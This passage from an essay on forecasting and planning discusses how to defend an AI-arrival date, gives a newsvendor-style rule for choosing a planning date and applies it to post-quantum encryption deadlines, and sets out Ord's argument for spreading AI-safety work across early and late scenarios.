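Those signs are good evidence that the guess of centuries was badly wrong, but Aaronson is recalling them from memory. In the comments on his 2008 essay, he gave a different sign of superhuman intelligence, a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less. Another commenter immediately objected that this bar was much higher than necessary. Aaronson also said that by the Singularity he meant overcoming death and misery by means such as uploading our brains, which hasn't happened. His guess about human-level AI now looks badly wrong, but his 2008 doubts about reaching the Singularity in that sense are still unresolved.

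### What makes a date defensible?

Evidence too thin to rule out a date doesn't justify picking whichever date is convenient. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as though it won't, because the experts consider that outcome credible too. Ord expects many government ministers to treat AI forecasts the same way. An eruption is unlikely, but the mayor acts as if the chance were zero, which no expert said. Someone who gives a median of 2045 makes the same mistake if they assume that nothing will happen before then.

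A late date is defensible only if the forecast behind it gives the early years a fair probability. In the lognormal example, a forecast with a median of 19 years gives a 12% chance of arrival within six years and a 26% chance within ten. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do worse on this point. If they had allowed even a one-in-ten chance that the contest judges' lowest figure (10%) was right, their estimate would have risen from 0.4% to about 1.4%, and they could not have called it less than 1%.

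In other respects, their forecast is a good model for people who expect a long wait. They state the threshold, so readers can see that the date is for something harder than an AI that merely matches experts. They name the obstacles, which lets readers argue about each one. They also make it fairly clear what would bring the date forward, such as a large enough fall in running costs.

A forecaster who names the obstacle has often already said what would change the date. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade. That reason was specific enough for people to check within months, and Wiblin uses Karpathy as an example of how abruptly opinion then reversed. If someone says only that intelligence is more complicated than we think, no observation would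 require them to move their date. A forecaster should also write down in advance what would change the date, since it is easy to raise the standard after a machine has met it, or to misremember what the standard was.

An early date has to meet the same standard. It needs a threshold, an explanation of how people will overcome the known obstacles in time, a fair chance of a much longer wait, and a description of evidence that would move the date later. On the lognormal curve, a median of six years implies a 30% chance of waiting more than ten years and an 11% chance of waiting more than 20. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He therefore leaves a 25% chance that even someone whose median date is 2045 has guessed too early.

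Broderick (2001) reports in *Excerpts from The Spike* that Dan Clemmensen expected a self-improving superintelligence to emerge from the internet before 1 May 2006. Clemmensen described how it might happen in one night, with a student using a program to improve itself. But he gave no chance of a longer wait, and he said it was illogical for anyone to agree with him. He thought technology was advancing so fast that most of the necessary change would come in the final year, so nobody could date the event a decade ahead.

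Broderick found that point persuasive, though he called the date preposterous. It also has some force against late dates. If an ability doubles every four months, seven-eighths of its final level arrives in the last year, so a large shortfall today doesn't show that the wait will be long. But steady doubling is easy to follow on a logarithmic scale, and people who measure it can see the threshold coming if they know where it is. Clemmensen's objection applies fully only when nobody can measure the growth or locate the threshold.

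William Newman, another commenter on *The Singularity Is Far*, made a better case for an early date. His threshold was a system that learns about as well as a baby's brain, running on perhaps $20 million of custom hardware. Judging by the number of genes involved, he thought its design need be no more complicated than the Unix operating system's. His rule of thumb was that engineers usually find a workable design within about a decade of having affordable hardware. If Moravec was right about the brain, that hardware would arrive by about 2018, which gives a date of 2028 at the latest. Anyone can dispute those steps, and we will soon be able to check the result. But Newman didn't say how likely his rule of thumb was to fail, so nobody can tell how surprised he would be if 2028 passed without such a machine.

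## Which date should a plan use?

Someone whose median date for a technology is 2038 does not have to plan for 2038. A plan also has to account for how bad it would be if the technology came earlier or later than expected. A traveller may allow 80 minutes for a drive to the airport that she still expects to take 40, because missing a flight is much worse than waiting at the gate.

### A rule for choosing the date

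Suppose a planner must choose the year x by which to be ready for a technology. The planner loses a for each year spent unprepared after the technology arrives, and b for each year spent ready before it arrives. Let F(x) be the planner's probability that the technology arrives before x.

Now suppose the planner considers moving x slightly later. If the technology has arrived by then, which has probability F(x), the delay costs a for each extra year. If it hasn't, the delay saves b. Delay is worthwhile as long as b × (1 − F(x)) is greater than a × F(x), so the best date is the one at which they are equal:

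F(x) = b/(a + b)

Operations researchers use the same formula to work out how many newspapers a seller should stock. If being caught unprepared is as bad as being ready too soon, the formula gives 50%, and the planner should use the median. If being caught unprepared is four times as bad, it gives 20%, and the planner should use the year by which the technology has a 20% chance of arriving.

The table applies the rule to lognormal beliefs with a median of 12 years, the example used since the first section.

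| Yearly cost of being unprepared, compared with being ready too soon | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1.0 | Sigma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 6.3 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Four times as much | 7.9 years | 5.2 years | 3.4 years |
| The same | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| A quarter as much | 18 years | 28 years | 42 years |

With a sigma of 1, the best planning date is about 5 years after October 2026, at the end of 2031, if being unprepared is four times as bad as being ready too soon. If being ready too soon is four times as bad as being unprepared, the best date is about 28 years away, in the middle of 2054. Greater uncertainty moves both dates further from the median.

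Two people with the same belief about when a technology will arrive can therefore be right to use different dates. For example, an official who writes safety rules for commercial fusion plants loses little by finishing early but may hold up an industry by finishing late, and so might plan for 2031. An electricity company with the same belief might plan to close its gas plants in 2054, because if it closes them before fusion arrives, it must buy expensive power elsewhere. If the official used the median date instead, the expected loss would be about a third higher.

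The rule assumes that costs build up year by year, but some losses come all at once. If being caught unprepared causes a one-time loss L, the planner should be ready when the hazard rate has risen to b/L, provided that preparing is worthwhile at all. If L equals the cost of 20 years of early readiness, that rate is 5% a year, which the curve with a sigma of 1 reaches after about two and a half years.

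Preparation also takes time. If a planner should be ready in five years but preparation takes ten, the planner is already late, and a more accurate forecast would hardly change what to do next.

### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Governments are now setting planning dates of this kind for encryption. Much of today's encryption and many digital signatures depend on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. A large, reliable quantum computer could solve them, but nobody has built one.

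Mosca and Piani wrote the latest expert survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. They asked 26 experts how likely such a machine was within various periods. The average answer was 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within 15, depending on how one reads the broad ranges respondents chose from. If we count from the end of 2025, the median date falls between about 2036 and 2040.

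The US government wants its most important systems ready well before then. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order from June 2026, covers the federal systems whose failure or exposure would do the most harm, excluding national security systems. The covered systems must use quantum-resistant methods to agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031. The target for the rest of the federal government is 2035, according to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*. Other governments have chosen similar years. Australia aims to finish by 2030, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, and Britain by 2035.

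A lognormal curve fitted to the survey's averages gives a 5 to 17% chance that the machine exists by the end of 2030. Under the cost rule, that is the best date for a system if each year of exposure is roughly 5 to 18 times as bad as each year of being ready too soon. For 2035, when the chance is 28 to 49%, the ratio is only between 1 and about 2.6. The government can therefore set two deadlines based on the same belief about quantum computers, because exposing its most sensitive systems would do far more damage than exposing the others. The order's dates are consistent with such a calculation, though it doesn't present them as the result of one.

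Exposure is harmful partly because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once the machine exists. Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that an organisation is in trouble if the time it needs to replace its encryption, plus the time its data must stay secret, is longer than the wait for the machine. Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years and it changes its encryption at the end of 2030. Its last vulnerable messages then need protection until the end of 2040, by which time the experts think a code-breaking computer is more likely than not, so the 2030 deadline is late for secrets like these. An adversary can't use the machine to forge signatures until it exists, which may be why the order allows an extra year for signatures.

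Replacement is also slow. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST published its plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST says that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. The first quantum-resistant standards came out in August 2024, so at that pace they would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. Hudson, who heads the OpenSSL Corporation, a maker of widely used encryption software, argues in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable* that since nobody can give a reliable date for the machine, each organisation should ask how long it would take to change its own cryptography.

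Hudson's question determines when to start but not how much to spend, because acting early also has drawbacks. Some of the new signatures are much larger than the old ones, which can slow down existing systems, and some organisations don't want to rely on new methods alone. These drawbacks differ between tasks, so the rule can give each task its own date. Listing where an organisation uses encryption is useful whether or not a quantum computer ever arrives, as Hudson points out, so b is close to zero for that task and the best date is now.

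The survey is weak evidence for an exact year. In a review subtitled *Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, Ivezic (2026) notes that the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 26, and that none was based in China. The middle answer covered 30 to 70%, so a few people changing their answers could move the average a lot. Soon after the survey closed, new papers sharply reduced estimates of how large a machine would have to be. Ivezic has a consultancy in the field and Mosca runs a security company, so both stand to gain from urgency. Even if the true chance by 2030 is only 2%, the 2030 deadline still makes sense for any system where a year of exposure is at least 49 times as bad as a year of being early.

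### Spreading effort across dates

The rule gives one date for one task, but a government or research community has many tasks, and each extra person it assigns to the same task adds less. In his Forethought essay, Ord therefore recommends a portfolio, with some work aimed at AI arriving soon and some that is useful only if AI arrives late.

He begins by advising governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early scenarios more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if transformative AI comes early. He gives different advice to people who already work on making advanced AI go well. He thinks they already hedge strongly and may even be betting on an early date, though he admits he doesn't know how they divide their effort.

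Work aimed at late arrival has to suit a world different from today's. If AI arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as now. Ord expects that neither will be a safe assumption by 2035, and he thinks unemployment caused by AI may have transformed public opinion by then. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on today's officials and companies, and more into slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

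Ord estimates how much value a slow project loses, using the example of a book that takes five years to plan, write and publish and for readers to take up. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book loses 20% of the value it would otherwise have. Under the lognormal belief with a median of 12 years and a sigma of 1, a five-year project would lose 19% and a ten-year project 43%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they allow for early arrival.

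One commenter on the essay agrees with much of it but argues that most people should still focus on early scenarios. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which would halve the book's value. Ord uses a different threshold, so the two probabilities aren't directly comparable. The commenter also thinks that work aimed at an early date mostly remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse tends to be less true.

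A simple calculation shows how much this transfer matters. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good if AI arrives within five years and some share of that if AI arrives later. A slow project does good only if AI takes more than five years. The table shows how many units of good the slow project must do in that case to match the quick one on average.

| Share of the quick project's value that remains if AI comes later | 20% chance of AI within five years | 50% chance of AI within five years |
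|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 2 |
| Half | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| None | 0.25 | 1 |

With a 20% chance of early arrival, the required value changes fivefold depending on the answer to the transfer question. Transfer probably varies a lot between projects. A good method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous should be useful in 2029 or 2040, but advice written for one administration may not outlast it. Another commenter doubts that focusing on early dates is harmless if AI comes late, because people have used the belief that AI is close to justify building it themselves, which speeds it up.

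The commenter who favours early scenarios also argues that work on them has more leverage, because less will have changed, so people can aim at companies and officials they know, and because early arrival is more dangerous. The familiarity argument is sound, and Ord's description of 2028 supports it. The danger argument is weaker, because extra work achieves most when the outcome is uncertain and would achieve very little if early arrival made disaster almost certain. If leverage tripled the quick project's value in early scenarios and left its value in late ones unchanged, the slow project would need to do 1.75 units of good to match it with a 20% chance of early arrival, and 4 units with a 50% chance. Ord thinks that a person's best option is often several times better than the next, so some slow projects would meet even the higher requirement.

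Neglect can be a reason to plan for either an early date or a late one. Ord accepts that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. But he sees far more appeals for work on very early scenarios than on late ones. If most of the field follows those appeals, late scenarios are the neglected ones, and the next person to join may do more good by working on them.

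The reply is convincing for someone who can do useful work this year and thinks early arrival is about as likely as not. It is much less convincing for a student choosing between a doctorate and a job they aren't yet qualified to do. It is also compatible with Ord's portfolio, because it applies only to "most people" and he asks only that some of the field's work be slow.

### Announcing the planning date

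A good planning date can be a very bad prediction. If the official in the fusion example announces 2031 as the year fusion will arrive, there is an 80% chance that 2031 will pass without it. If being unprepared were nine times as bad as being early, the right planning date would have a 90% chance of passing without the event. A more cautious plan uses an earlier date, so its author is more likely to look foolish if people take that date as a prediction.

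Readers can easily mistake a deadline for a forecast. ITPro's *Quantum threats* describes 2029 as a milestone that Google set for its own security. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, also calls it a deadline, and says that his job is to assess the risk to his users, not to forecast when the machine will arrive. But National Law Review tells company directors that Google says the machine itself could arrive as early as 2029. Google may well think that possible, but a company can set a 2029 deadline even if it thinks the machine is unlikely to arrive by then.

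Ord counts lost credibility among the drawbacks of planning only for the early arrival of AI. He fears that by 2035 people who warned about AI may have lost much of their influence, because so many years will have passed without the changes they described. They would lose it in the scenario where they still had time to use it. Someone who publicises an early date as a hedge can therefore damage the slow projects in the same portfolio. Keeping quiet about early arrival is also risky, because officials need to hear about a 20% chance of something that serious.

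A planner can avoid most of this problem by stating the chance together with the reason for acting on it: "We think there is a one-in-five chance of this by 2031, and we want to be ready because being late would be much worse than being early." The American order on encryption gives agencies a deadline but doesn't predict when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist, so the order won't have been wrong if there isn't one by the end of 2030.
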